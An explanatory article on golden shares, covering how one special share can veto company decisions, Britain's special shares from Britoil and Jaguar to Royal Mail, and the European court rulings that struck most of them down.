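# Golden shares: government veto rights in strategic companies and in AI developers

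## What is a golden share, and how can one share block a decision?

A golden share is a share in a company that lets its holder, nearly always a government, block certain decisions no matter how few other votes it has. It is usually a single share with a token face value. Golden shares date from the 1980s, when Britain sold many of its state industries and kept one "special share" in some of them. British company documents still usually use that name. Britain now holds a golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems and another in Rolls-Royce, which builds jet engines and the reactors for nuclear submarines. President Trump holds one in U.S. Steel, according to a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register, and people have proposed government stakes and vetoes in the companies that train the most capable AI models.

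A golden share carries more power than its size would suggest. *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025), an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines a golden share by the rights it gives a government. Company law helps explain how one share can carry such rights.

### Votes, boards and classes of share

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which manages the business mostly by appointing executives. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many large American companies registered in that state, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason. Ordinary shares usually carry one vote each, so whoever buys most of them can replace the board.

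Every company also has founding rules, called the articles of association in Britain and the certificate of incorporation (or charter) in Delaware. They set out what each share entitles its holder to and which decisions need more than the board's approval. Anyone who later buys a share is bound by them. In Britain, shareholders can change the rules by special resolution, which requires at least 75% of the votes, as the law firm Harper James explains. In Delaware, the board proposes a change and a majority of the voting stock must approve it.

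A company may issue several classes of share with different rights. The Delaware Code allows classes with full, limited or no voting rights, and with any "special rights" the charter states. Preferred stock is a class whose holders have priority over ordinary shareholders, typically for dividends or for repayment if the company closes down.

A golden share is often a preferred share with almost no financial rights. For example, when the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's EP Group was buying the parent company of Royal Mail, the British postal company, it agreed to create a special share for the government. EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024) sets out the terms. The share has a face value of £1, pays no dividend and carries no vote at shareholders' meetings. Its only financial preference is that if Royal Mail closes down, the government gets its £1 back before anyone else gets anything.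 Royal Mail issued the share in 2025, the Morning Star reported.

Without legal protection, a majority of shareholders could vote away the privileges of a smaller class of shares. Section 630 of Britain's Companies Act allows a company to change a class's rights only by the procedure in its articles or, if they contain none, with the consent of that class. This requires either written consent from three-quarters of the class or a special resolution at a separate meeting of its holders. Parliament wrote the rule for things like dividend and voting rights, but a golden share uses it for the more ambitious purpose of protecting a government's veto over company decisions.

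### The clause that does the blocking

A government minister holds a £1 Special Share in BAE Systems. Article 11 of the company's *Articles of Association* (2025) lists other articles, including the limits on foreign shareholdings and the citizenship rules for directors. Amending or removing any of them is "deemed to be a variation of the rights attaching to the Special Share", so the change takes effect only if the minister consents in writing. Without this wording, a rule about who may sit on the board would not naturally be read as a right belonging to the share.

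The list includes Article 11 itself. Without that entry, shareholders with 75% of the votes could delete the article and then do what it forbids. Section 630 closes a similar gap in statute by treating a change to the clause on how class rights may be changed as a change to the rights themselves. If a company has adopted a stricter procedure than the statutory one, it must follow the stricter one, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). BAE's list also covers the definitions of "Special Share", "Special Shareholder" and "United Kingdom". Otherwise a hostile majority could leave the wording of Article 11 unchanged and redefine the special shareholder as someone else.

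A hypothetical British company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and a minister holds one special share with no vote. The company's articles of association treat a sale of the whole business as a variation of the special share's rights. The board negotiates a sale and puts it to the shareholders. All the ordinary shares are voted, and 99 million votes are in favour, far more than the 75 million that even a special resolution would need.

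But the articles also require approval from the special class, which consists of one share held by the minister. A three-quarters majority of that class therefore requires the minister's consent. The minister refuses or never replies, so the resolution has no effect. The 99% then try to delete the clause, but that also needs the minister's written consent and fails in the same way.

The government would have needed more than 25 million ordinary shares to block the special resolution. At £10 a share, they would have cost over £250 million, compared with £1 for the special share. Bauerle Danzman calls this "substantial strategic control on the cheap".

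Many important decisions never reach a shareholders' vote, though, so they need a different kind of restriction. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) use the deemed-variation technique for amendments and for a voluntary winding-up, but they also restrict the board directly. Without the minister's prior written consent, the directors may not sell all or a "material part" of the submarine nuclear business, or of the group as a whole. A part is material if it makes up at least 25% of the relevant net assets or average profits, or if it sells for at least 25% of those net assets. The prohibition also applies when a subsidiary issues so many new shares to an outsider that Rolls-Royce loses control of it.

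An amendment to the articles made without the government's consent does not take effect, but the effect of a forbidden deal with an outsider is less clear. Under the Royal Mail terms, third parties need not check whether the company obtained consent, and the veto does not limit the company's legal capacity towards them. A foreign landlord who let Royal Mail a new head office would therefore probably have a good lease even if the government had not consented. The government would have to seek a remedy against the company and its owners, ideally before anyone signed. EP Group's deed helps because it lets the government seek an injunction against a threatened breach of the deed, and EP Group has waived the argument that damages would be enough.

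American drafters get a similar result in a slightly different way. Under the Delaware Code, a class gets its own vote on any charter amendment that adversely changes its "powers, preferences, or special rights", even if its shares otherwise carry no votes. The courts read those words narrowly. In 2022 Fox Corporation, which has a class of non-voting stock, amended its charter to shield its officers from some damages claims. In the ruling published by Delaware Courts, the state's Supreme Court held that the non-voting holders had no right to a separate vote, because the amendment did not change any right specific to their class. So a government that wants a veto over a Delaware company's headquarters cannot rely on the general statute and has to get each veto written into the charter as a right of its own share. The law leaves plenty of room for this, since a charter may restrict the board's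 powers and may make a share's rights depend on a finding by an outside person or body.

### Caps, vetoes, seats and information

Golden shares in practice come with some mixture of four kinds of right.

An **ownership cap** limits how much of the company any one holder, or foreigners in general, may own or vote. It can apply to takeover offers, which a veto over company decisions doesn't cover. In such an offer, shareholders sell their own shares, and the target company makes no decision that a special shareholder could block. EP Group took over Royal Mail's parent this way, offering every shareholder a deal worth 370 pence a share. BAE and Rolls-Royce both restrict the votes that a foreign person may control. Their boards can adjust the limit with the minister's approval, but not below 15%.

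A **veto** means the company needs the golden shareholder's consent for certain listed acts. Royal Mail needs consent to move its headquarters or centre of operations out of the United Kingdom, to restructure so as to move its tax residence abroad, or to change the terms of the share. If its board reasonably concludes, on independent advice, that new British taxes unfairly target the company and do it real damage, the veto over headquarters and tax ends and the company may redeem the share. ABC News' *UK government approves $4.6-billion takeover of Royal Mail by a Czech billionaire* said the government must also approve key changes of ownership, but the share's terms contain no such power. EP Group instead made a contractual promise to keep control for three years and to notify the minister before agreeing to sell.

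**Seats on the board** let a government take part in decisions earlier. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, even directors with extra votes, and only that class can remove them without cause. The British shares give the government less power over the board. BAE and Rolls-Royce must have directors who are British citizens, but the minister does not choose them.

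**Information rights** help the holder learn of a decision in time to veto it. At BAE and Rolls-Royce, the minister receives notice of shareholders' meetings and may attend and speak. Rolls-Royce must also notify the minister of any change to the definitions in its articles, and the change can go ahead if no objection arrives within 20 business days.

The golden share in Royal Mail gives the government no more information rights than any other shareholder has. The government gets its information by contract instead, through a signed compliance notice each year and, if it asks, a monitor from a major accountancy firm, paid for by EP Group. Those arrangements last five years but the veto has no end date, so from the sixth year the government may have little information to help it decide when to use the veto.

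### What a golden share is not

An *equity stake* gives its owner a share of the profits and, usually, votes in proportion to its size. A government with 10 million ordinary shares in the made-up company above would collect a tenth of every dividend but would still lose the vote on the sale.

*Investment screening* is a legal power to review and block purchases of companies, even if the state owns no part of them. The German government used it to stop Chinese investors from buying a chip plant, according to Tim Oswald's essay *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

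*Regulation* imposes duties on a company no matter who its shareholders are. For example, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, requires Royal Mail to deliver first-class letters six days a week at one price across the country.

*Nationalization* transfers ownership of a company to the state, along with its profits and losses. The British government nationalized Rolls-Royce's aero-engine business in 1971, after the company collapsed.

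One company can be subject to several of these controls at once. Royal Mail's new owner needed national security clearance to buy the company, which Ofcom regulates, and also granted the government a golden share. People argue about whether a golden share amounts to nationalization. Bauerle Danzman says the government did not nationalize U.S. Steel, because it took no equity from anybody and will earn no return, but she thinks it certainly controls the company.

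### Why governments want one

According to Oswald, governments selling off energy, telecoms and defence companies traditionally used golden shares to prevent hostile takeovers, keep essential services running and stabilise important firms in a crisis. The lists in the BAE and Rolls-Royce articles fit these aims well, since foreign control of an arms maker and the sale of a submarine reactor business are plainly security matters.

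The case for the Royal Mail share is different. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Royal Mail remains based in UK in deal to bolster key services*, the British government cited jobs, tax receipts and an "iconic national institution", and stressed that the company would stay fully private without day-to-day interference. It also pointed out that the restrictions bind future owners, which is the best argument for using a share and not only a contract. EP Group's own obligations mostly lapse if it sells Royal Mail. A buyer within the first five years must take on the deed, but only for the rest of that period, whereas the company's articles still apply whoever buys it. However, the share does not cover the service that customers care about, which Ofcom's rules and the deed have to protect.

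Oswald objects that golden shares put off harmless investors along with dangerous ones, whereas screening can single out a particular buyer. This seems right about the Rolls-Royce clause, which requires the company to get consent to sell its submarine business to anyone, even a British buyer. That is presumably the intention with such a business. The objection is weaker for BAE's ownership limit, which applies only to foreigners, but that limit applies equally to a Norwegian pension fund and a hostile state.

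## What happened to the special shares Britain kept in its privatized companies?

Britain began keeping special shares in 1982, when it sold Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials for medicine and research, and Britoil, a North Sea oil company. Nigel Lawson, who set up the Britoil share as energy secretary, told MPs that it would deter any buyer the government considered unacceptable. The government kept a special share in the car maker Jaguar, which it sold in 1984, to keep off unwelcome bidders in the company's "formative years", a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986).

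Most of the special shares followed a pattern that a Treasury minister described in Hansard (1996). The company's articles stopped any person, or group acting together, from holding more than 15% of the shares, and the board could take away the votes on any excess. Changing that limit required both a shareholders' vote and the written consent of the minister holding the special share. That minister could also redeem the special share at any time by returning it to the company for its face value, usually £1. The arrangement gave ministers a say in who owned a company but almost none in how it did business.

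The government took no special share in BP when it sold its stake in 1987, on the grounds that BP had always been in the private sector. Kuwait's state investment office then built up a large holding. According to Hansard (1988), the government accepted a recommendation from the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the competition authority, that the Kuwaitis cut their holding to 9.9%. Ministers could therefore limit a foreign holding in an oil company without a special share.

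Some of the shares had an end date. Jaguar was to redeem its share on 31 December 1990, and Enterprise Oil, another North Sea company, at the end of 1988 unless certain circumstances arose, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988). Amersham's share could not be redeemed before 31 March 1988. A table in Hansard (1995) lists special shares in 30 companies, only 14 of which have an expiry date. A minister told MPs in Hansard (2001) that there were "no set criteria" for ending the rest and that the government treated each case on its merits.

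### Britoil, 1987 to 1988

The Britoil share was more powerful than the usual special share. If anyone bid for or obtained more than half of the company's ordinary shares, article 71C allowed the minister to call a shareholders' meeting and outvote all other shareholders on any resolution, so a bidder could buy most of Britoil and still be unable to choose its directors. Lawson reminded MPs that the articles also left the running of the business to the directors, "to the exclusion of the company in general meeting" (Hansard, 1988).

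In December 1987, as BP prepared to bid for Britoil, the Treasury under Lawson, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced that "in present circumstances" it intended to use the share to stop any bidder from gaining control of the board. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, repeated the position in a letter to the leader of the opposition (Thatcher 1988). BP continued anyway, and by 1 February it had 29.8% of Britoil and an agreement to buy another 24% from the American company Arco, for a total of nearly 54% (Hansard 1988).

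BP owned most of Britoil's shares but did not control the deciding votes, so it had a reason to bargain. Lawson announced the result on 23 February (Hansard, 1988). BP promised to try to increase the oil it could recover from Britoil's fields by at least 5%. By 1990 it planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on exploration, compared with about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. It would run its British, Norwegian and Irish oil production from Glasgow, and the takeover would not reduce staff numbers in Glasgow and Aberdeen. The choice of Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors would need the government's agreement. In return, the government did not intend to use any of its rights as long as BP kept these promises.

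John Smith, the opposition spokesman, called this a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and quoted the government's promises from 1982. Lawson replied that he had only promised to keep out unacceptable buyers, and that BP was acceptable. His 1982 statements support his account of the promise, but Smith had also found a statement by a Scottish minister that the articles contained "effective safeguards for Britoil's independence", with no exception for acceptable buyers. The Treasury's December announcement had also referred to "any bidder". Smith seems to have had the better argument, though the government had left itself a way out by saying "in present circumstances".

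The value of the assurances is harder to judge. BP put them in a letter of 32 paragraphs, and some were vague. BP wrote only that it "expects" to increase its support for university research, as the MP Tam Dalyell pointed out. Lawson said that if BP broke its promises, the government could use the share to remove the whole board of Britoil and appoint another, which would have been a serious penalty.

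The government redeemed the share in July 1990, and Hansard (1990) records the arguments on both sides. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, said that BP had fully kept its assurances. He said that estimated reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5%, that BP was confident of spending £310 million on drilling that year, and that it had about 500 more staff in Scotland. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, replied that the Commons energy committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and was not convinced that BP had honoured the spirit of its promise on Scottish jobs. He also complained that BP was counting wells on land it had since sold. According to Morrison's figures, BP would operate 39 of the 87 wells planned for 1990, and its partners and other companies would operate the rest.

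Beating a 5% target by that much suggests the target was easy. Exploration had collapsed with the oil price in 1986, so some recovery was likely under any owner, and the MP Alex Salmond said that BP's planned spending for 1990 was below what the two companies had spent in 1985. The assurances also covered only the years up to 1990. When asked what he could do if drilling fell away from 1991, Morrison said that BP would be able to operate like any other international oil company. The government had exchanged a power with no end date for promises that lasted less than three years. The Treasury did not get a price for the share either, because only a minister or the Treasury's solicitor could hold it, according to Hansard (1990), so BP could not buy it.

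### Jaguar, 1989

The government's special share in Jaguar was typical, with a 15% limit on any one holder. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar* reported that the American car makers General Motors and Ford were both building stakes in the company by the autumn of 1989. *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (Prokesch, 1989) reported that Jaguar's chairman, Sir John Egan, preferred General Motors, which wanted a large stake but not the whole company.

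On 31 October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told the Commons that he would consent to lifting the limit if 75% of the votes were in favour. The share still had 14 months to run. Ridley had not consulted the company, and Egan learned of the decision at 11.45 that morning, according to Hansard's *Jaguar plc*. Within three days Ford had agreed to buy all of Jaguar for nearly $2.38 billion.

Ridley explained that the share was causing uncertainty (Hansard, 1989). Bidders and shareholders had to guess what he would do with it, and the board was already looking for a richer partner. He had some support from the opposition. Its trade spokesman, Bryan Gould, had written to him in September asking whether it would be better to settle the matter soon than to wait for the share to expire.

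But Gould also wanted guarantees from the buyer, and he asked why Ridley had not negotiated them "while he still had a negotiating card in his hand". Ridley replied that protecting the company's interests was the board's job, and that he would soon have had no bargaining position because the share was about to expire. He added that the share had never given the government control over factories, research or new models.

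That was an accurate description of the share, but the Britoil share had given Lawson no formal right over exploration budgets or university fellowships either, and he had obtained promises about both. The expiry date is a better reason, because BP faced a minister who could outvote it indefinitely, while Ford could have waited until 1991. With General Motors competing for the same company, though, a 14-month delay would still have hurt Ford. Ridley could probably have got something in return for lifting the limit, but he thought it wrong to try.

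### Water and electricity, 1994 to 1996

The special shares in the privatized water and electricity companies ended in a more orderly way. The prospectus for the water companies had set out how their special shares would end, and the government redeemed the one in Welsh Water on 31 December 1994. An MP complained in Hansard (1995) that nobody had corrected publicity about the share's "continued existence" that winter. The shares in the 12 regional electricity companies, which distributed power in England and Wales, expired on 31 March 1995.

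Within days an opposition MP warned, in another Hansard (1995) exchange, that the companies would become "very juicy targets". *Golden shares*, a Financial Times column, reports that all but one of the 12 electricity companies had new owners within two years, and attributes the rush of bids to the end of the shares. That at least explains the timing, because a buyer had needed the minister's agreement to go beyond 15% while the limit was in force.

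Ministers could still block takeovers under ordinary merger law. When the value of the electricity bids reached £14 billion, the trade secretary, Ian Lang, referred two of the biggest to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, as Fagan and Rodgers reported in *The Independent*. Both were attempts by power generators to buy distributors. National Power had bid £2.8 billion for Southern Electric, and PowerGen had bid £1.95 billion for Midlands Electricity. Lang later barred both takeovers.

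The government still held special shares in the two generators, and these had no expiry date. In April 1996 the American utility Southern Company, which already owned a British distributor it had bought for £1.1 billion, said it was considering a deal with National Power. Lang refused to meet the Americans before announcing on 2 May that he would keep the special shares in both generators because the electricity market was not yet fully competitive. The decision "blocks its intended transaction", according to Southern Company's *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996).

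National Power's shares fell nearly 6% that day, down 32p to 527p, and The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators* reported that analysts could not understand the reasoning. Their confusion is understandable, because Lang's concern was competition, but the 15% limit applied to every buyer, including one with no other business in British electricity. A merger inquiry could have decided whether the distributor Southern already owned posed a competition problem.

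The two generators later asked the government to redeem the shares, and it agreed. By then ministers thought competition and regulation were strong enough that the shares were no longer needed. After deciding to redeem each share, the trade secretary asked the company for extra benefits for consumers, according to Hansard (2001).

### What is left in defence and nuclear power

A ministerial answer in Hansard (2000) lists 25 companies with special shares. By March 2014 there were 11, and the Ministry of Defence was responsible for five of them, according to the National Audit Office's *Companies in government* (2015).

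Much of the fall followed a European court ruling in 2003 against the share in the airport operator BAA. In 2004 the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, announced that the government would end its special shares in National Grid Transco and four other energy companies. She kept two of the powers over British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations. The government would still have to consent to anyone buying more than 15% of the company and to the sale of any nuclear station, but it could refuse only on national security grounds.

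Hewitt gave up the broader powers over British Energy's business. She said in Hansard (2004) that these powers "have not protected, and will not protect" the government's economic interest in the company, which existed because the government had to pay for nuclear clean-up if the company could not. She relied on contracts to make British Energy contribute to the cost.

The defence companies in a Hansard (2003) list include BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce, the research company QinetiQ, the naval dockyards at Rosyth and Devonport, and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The special shares in such companies often carried extra rules. The Treasury's 1996 description mentions rules on the nationality of chief executives and other directors, sales of important assets, and "the aggregate level of foreign ownership", meaning the total held by all foreigners.

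Companies disliked the limit on total foreign ownership because it shut out investors who didn't want control. British Aerospace, the forerunner of BAE Systems, asked the government to raise its limit in 1985. Ridley raised the limits at both British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce in August 1989, after an agreement with the European Commission. He treated the four years of letters with British Aerospace as commercially confidential, according to Hansard (1989). The current limit at both companies applies to each foreign holder separately. This is looser, since many foreign investors with small holdings could together own most of the company. It also fits the purpose better, because scattered pension funds are much less likely than a single large shareholder to take control of an arms maker. Both companies must still have British directors.

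The government also continued to create special shares. In 2015 the Ministry of Justice sold 21 companies that supervised offenders on probation and kept a special share in each, although the total price was only £365,000. In April of that year, the Ministry of Defence acquired a special share in a fuel pipeline company.

### Arm, Royal Mail and British Steel

Foreign bids for defence suppliers revived political interest in golden shares. City A.M. reported in *Take 'golden share' in British defence firms to block foreign takeovers* that when the American company Parker Hannifin offered £6.3 billion for Meggitt, members of the Commons defence committee urged the government to acquire shares in firms essential to national security.

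In 2022 the MP Tom Tugendhat went further, asking the government to take both a special share and a 25.1% stake in the chip designer Arm. Arm's Japanese owner, SoftBank, had failed to sell it to Nvidia and was planning to list it in New York. The 25.1% stake would have been enough to block a special resolution, and would have given the government a return if Arm did well. The Financial Times columnist accepted government vetoes for national security but thought it wrong to impose them on technology companies, partly because they deprive other shareholders of the chance to sell. Arm listed in New York in 2023 without a government share.

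The government took a special share in Royal Mail when EP Group bought its parent company. It cleared the deal in December 2024, and holders of 80.06% of the shares had accepted the offer by the end of April 2025 (King, 2025, *Royal Mail shareholders approve Křetínský buyout*). As at Britoil, the government let the buyer proceed in return for promises, but it drafted them far more carefully. BP had given its assurances in a letter, and Lawson named the removal of Britoil's board as the penalty for breaking them. EP Group signed an enforceable deed that requires it to report its own breaches. Before it takes large sums out of the business, it must normally give a month's notice, with figures showing that it meets agreed limits on debt.

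UK Government Investments (2026), the state body that advises on such deals, lists Royal Mail's brand, workforce and net zero commitments among the things the undertakings protect. The special share protects none of the three, so the government could not use it to stop the company from dropping its net zero plans after the deed expires.

British Steel shows another limit of special shares, which is that a veto may not be enough to keep a plant open. The government had a special share in the state steel company after privatizing it in the 1980s, and Hansard lists that share among those that had expired or been redeemed by about 2000. In April 2025 the government feared that the owner of the present British Steel would suddenly close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. It passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act to keep them going, and in May 2026 the prime minister announced legislation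 that would allow nationalization, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *British Steel nationalisation plans* (2026) explains. A 15% ownership limit would not have helped, and even a veto over closing the furnaces would not have paid for the coal, so the government needed the power to give orders and spend money.

### How often did ministers refuse?

The government did not formally refuse consent in any of the cases above. Lawson announced that he would use the Britoil share, but then made a bargain instead. Ridley promised his consent before Jaguar's shareholders had voted. Lang came closest to a veto in 1996, when his decision to leave the 15% limit in place ended the Southern Company deal. The press called this a veto, but Southern had not yet made a bid.

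Most recorded uses of the special shares were approvals. In February 2000 a Treasury minister said he knew of three uses in the previous year, in which the government had consented to restructurings at the request of BG (the former British Gas), Cable and Wireless, and ScottishPower. He added that officials had not had time to establish whether there were others. The Independent reported that the Treasury once had trouble remembering how many special shares it still owned.

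The number of formal vetoes on the public record is zero, or one if Lang's decision counts. The true number could be higher, because some dealings were confidential, as with British Aerospace. The count also excludes companies that never bid because of the limit. Lawson told MPs in 1988 that the special share had prevented any foreign takeover of Britoil for more than five years. That may be true but would be hard to prove, since companies that decide against a bid rarely announce it.

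## Why did European judges strike most golden shares down?

The European ruling that led Britain to give up several of its special shares in 2004 was one of a series. From the late 1990s, the European Commission, which enforces EU law, challenged the powers that governments had kept in companies they had privatized. When it could not reach a settlement, it sued in the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Governments lost most of these cases, usually because they had kept a veto without specifying when they would use it.

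### The legal test

EU law bans all restrictions on the movement of capital among member states and between them and the rest of the world. The ban is now in Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Buying shares counts as a movement of capital, particularly when the buyer gets enough to take part in running the company.

In the European Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2002), the French government pointed out that its golden share treated French and other European buyers alike. The judges held that this was no defence. A rule breaks the ban on restricting capital movements if it is liable to deter investors from other member states, even if it deters domestic investors just as much. Almost any golden share does that, since it is usually meant to deter buyers. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the government can justify the restriction.

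The judges accepted that a government may have good reason to keep some influence over a privatized company that provides public or strategic services. But the power must serve public security or another overriding public interest, apply regardless of nationality, and be proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose and goes no further than necessary. A government may not require advance approval of deals if being notified afterwards would be enough. If it does require approval, it must use objective criteria that companies know beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to challenge the decision in court.

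Governments cannot decide alone what counts as public security. They have to show "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society".

The Court's adviser, Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, had been more lenient than the judges, who are not bound by his opinions. He thought states could organise company ownership in strategic sectors as long as they did not discriminate against citizens of other member states, according to the European Court of Justice's 2001 press release on his opinion. He had some support in the treaty, which leaves each country's system of property ownership alone. The Commission replied that these cases were about the state controlling how private people divided up property it had already sold, not about property it owned. The judges agreed that the ownership clause could not excuse such privileges.

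### Elf Aquitaine and the Belgian pipelines

On 4 June 2002 the Court ruled on golden shares in France, Belgium and Portugal. It found unlawful the Portuguese rules, which limited foreign holdings in privatized companies and required the finance minister's approval for holdings above 10%. The French and Belgian cases are easier to compare with each other, because both governments said they were protecting energy supplies.

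A 1993 decree gave France a golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. Investors needed the economy minister's approval to hold more than 10%, 20% or one third of the shares or votes, and needed new approval after a change of control or if they began acting with others. The minister could also oppose selling or pledging majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including Elf's companies in Gabon and Congo.

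France argued that it had little oil of its own and that in a serious crisis it would have to requisition Elf's reserves abroad, which it could do only if Elf's headquarters stayed in France. The judges accepted that securing a minimum supply of oil was a legitimate aim. But the decree mentioned only "the national interest", so investors could not know when the minister would approve a purchase. The judges thought such wide discretion could shut out investors altogether, which was far more than an oil crisis required.

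France had tried to fix this in 1999 by sending the Commission a draft that required approval only where a purchase "might threaten to disrupt France's supplies of petroleum products". The Commission considered the draft inadequate and sued over the original decree. The draft would have tied the power to its purpose, but it still required approval in advance and left the minister to judge the threat. France complied with the ruling, and the Commission closed the case in May 2003, as Agence Europe's *New infringement procedure against Portugal (foreign investments)* (2003) reported. The French state still holds special shares in a few other companies.

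Belgium had golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) describes how they worked. The company had to notify the energy minister before it sold, pledged or changed the use of its pipelines or other strategic assets. The minister then had 21 days to oppose the plan as harmful to the national interest in energy. Two non-voting government representatives also sat on each board. If they thought a decision went against energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The decision became final unless the minister annulled it within another eight working days.

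The judges let the Belgian golden shares stand because the companies made their own decisions first, the minister could intervene only over strategic assets and within strict deadlines, and a court could review the minister's reasons. The Commission had objected that a veto cannot produce gas, and that Belgium would do better to encourage long-term supply contracts or set precise standards for the companies. The judges disagreed because planning might be too slow in an emergency, and detailed standards could restrict the companies more than an occasional veto.

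The Belgian and French powers were more alike than the different rulings suggest. Belgium's "national interest in the energy sector" is a vague criterion. France's power over the four Elf subsidiaries, like Belgium's powers, let the government object without requiring prior approval, but the judges still struck it down. Evidence for some of the Belgian safeguards came from the government, which told the judges that the minister had to give formal reasons and that the courts could review them. The Commission did not contradict this.

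The clearest difference is that the Belgian minister had no say over who bought shares in the companies. Oswald, in a Verfassungsblog essay, calls the Belgian case a potential blueprint for lawful golden shares. Governments have probably made little use of it because many of them wanted golden shares to keep out unwelcome owners, which a Belgian-style share does not do.

### Britain's argument in the BAA case

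The next rulings came on 13 May 2003, against Spain and Britain. Spain had required government approval for major decisions at five privatized companies. According to the European Court of Justice's press release *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules Regulating Special Shares* (2003), the judges saw no public service to protect at the tobacco company or the commercial bank. They accepted the aim of protecting supplies of oil, electricity and telephone services but found the government's discretion too wide. They also held that limiting the powers to ten years did not make them lawful.

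Britain took a different line over BAA, the airport operator, which it had privatized in 1987 with the usual £1 special share and 15% limit. BAA needed the minister's consent to wind itself up or to dispose of certain airports. Britain argued that these rules needed no justification, and did not claim that they served a public interest.

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), Britain told the European Court of Justice that its special share in BAA was simply one of the classes of shares that British company law allows. It argued that BAA's articles of association were not legislation and that a state may do business on the same terms as anyone else. It warned that if the special share was unlawful, so was every class of shares with more voting power than another, and that ordinary shareholders could then use the treaty to renegotiate the rights they had bought.

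The judges rejected this because the restrictions did not come from the normal operation of company law. A minister had approved BAA's articles, as the Airports Act 1986 required, so the state was using public authority. This also seems a good answer to Britain's warning, since a founder who keeps extra votes has no Act of Parliament to rely on. The reasoning is less decisive for a government that bargains for a special share as a private investor might, with no statute requiring the company to accept its terms.

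Britain expressly declined to argue that an overriding public interest justified its restrictions, so the judges did not consider whether one did. The government might have been able to defend a veto over selling an airport if, as in Belgium, it had to act by a deadline and give reasons. The 15% limit would have been much harder to defend because it applied to every buyer.

BAA's shares rose by less than 2% on the ruling, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. Investors may have expected the result after the French case or doubted that anyone wanted to buy the company. In 2006 a consortium led by the Spanish construction group Ferrovial took over BAA, a takeover that the 15% limit would have prevented.

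The special shares in British defence companies survived. The treaty lets member states protect their essential security interests in the arms trade, and Davies, writing after the judgment, saw little chance that the Commission would pursue the shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. The Court's test stopped mattering for Britain's newer shares once the country left the single market at the end of 2020. That made the Royal Mail share easier to defend, because the government had justified it partly by citing jobs and tax receipts, and the Court does not accept economic justifications.

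### Volkswagen

Germany had put its special rights in a statute, the Volkswagen Act of 1960. The Act capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and required a majority of more than 80% for decisions that normally need 75%. Lower Saxony, with about 20% of the votes, could therefore block those decisions alone. The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board.

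The Court ruled against these provisions in 2007. Germany repealed the cap and the right to appoint board members but kept the 80% rule, and the Commission sued again. The Court dismissed that case in 2013 because it had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony still has its veto, but it must hold about a fifth of the votes to use it, unlike the holder of a £1 golden share.

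### Portugal Telecom and Vivo, 2010

Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica jointly controlled Vivo, Brazil's biggest mobile operator. In 2010 Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake. Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted overwhelmingly to sell, but the Portuguese government used its golden shares to block the sale, as City AM's *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU* reported. The government held 500 golden shares, according to Agence Europe's *Exercising special rights attributed to Portuguese state with its "golden shares"* (2010).

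The Court ruled against the golden shares on 8 July, about a week after the veto. The timing was a coincidence, as the Commission had started the case in 2008 over the rights themselves, not their use against Telefónica. Portugal said that it needed the shares to keep the telephone network available in a crisis, war or terrorist attack. Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal* reports that the judges accepted this as a possible ground of public security, but Portugal had not explained how the shares would help, and nothing limited when the government could use them. The veto somewhat supported the judges' view, because it concerned a stake in a Brazilian mobile company, which had no obvious connection to keeping Portuguese telephones working in a war.

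The ruling did not complete the sale. Portugal had about three months to comply before the Commission could start a case that might lead to daily fines, according to RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal*. Telefónica had already extended its offer until 16 July, as *EU rules against Portugal's use of golden share in Brazil deal* reported, and some analysts expected the government to press the company for concessions. At the end of July the two companies agreed on a price of €7.5 billion, and Portugal Telecom said it would buy a stake in another Brazilian operator, Oi.

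The final price was €350 million, or about 5%, above the offer that the government had blocked. The veto may well have helped raise the price, although Telefónica had also increased its bid before the vote. As at Britoil, a government used a special share to bargain, this time even after losing in court. Portugal gave up its golden shares in 2011.

### From shares to screening laws

Governments increasingly turned to investment screening, which can cover whole sectors. Italy replaced its special powers in privatized companies with a statute in 2012. The EU's first screening regulation became fully operational in October 2020, according to National Law Review's *Harmonised, Not Uniform* (2026). The regulation let governments and the Commission exchange information and raise concerns about foreign purchases, but did not require any country to screen those purchases.

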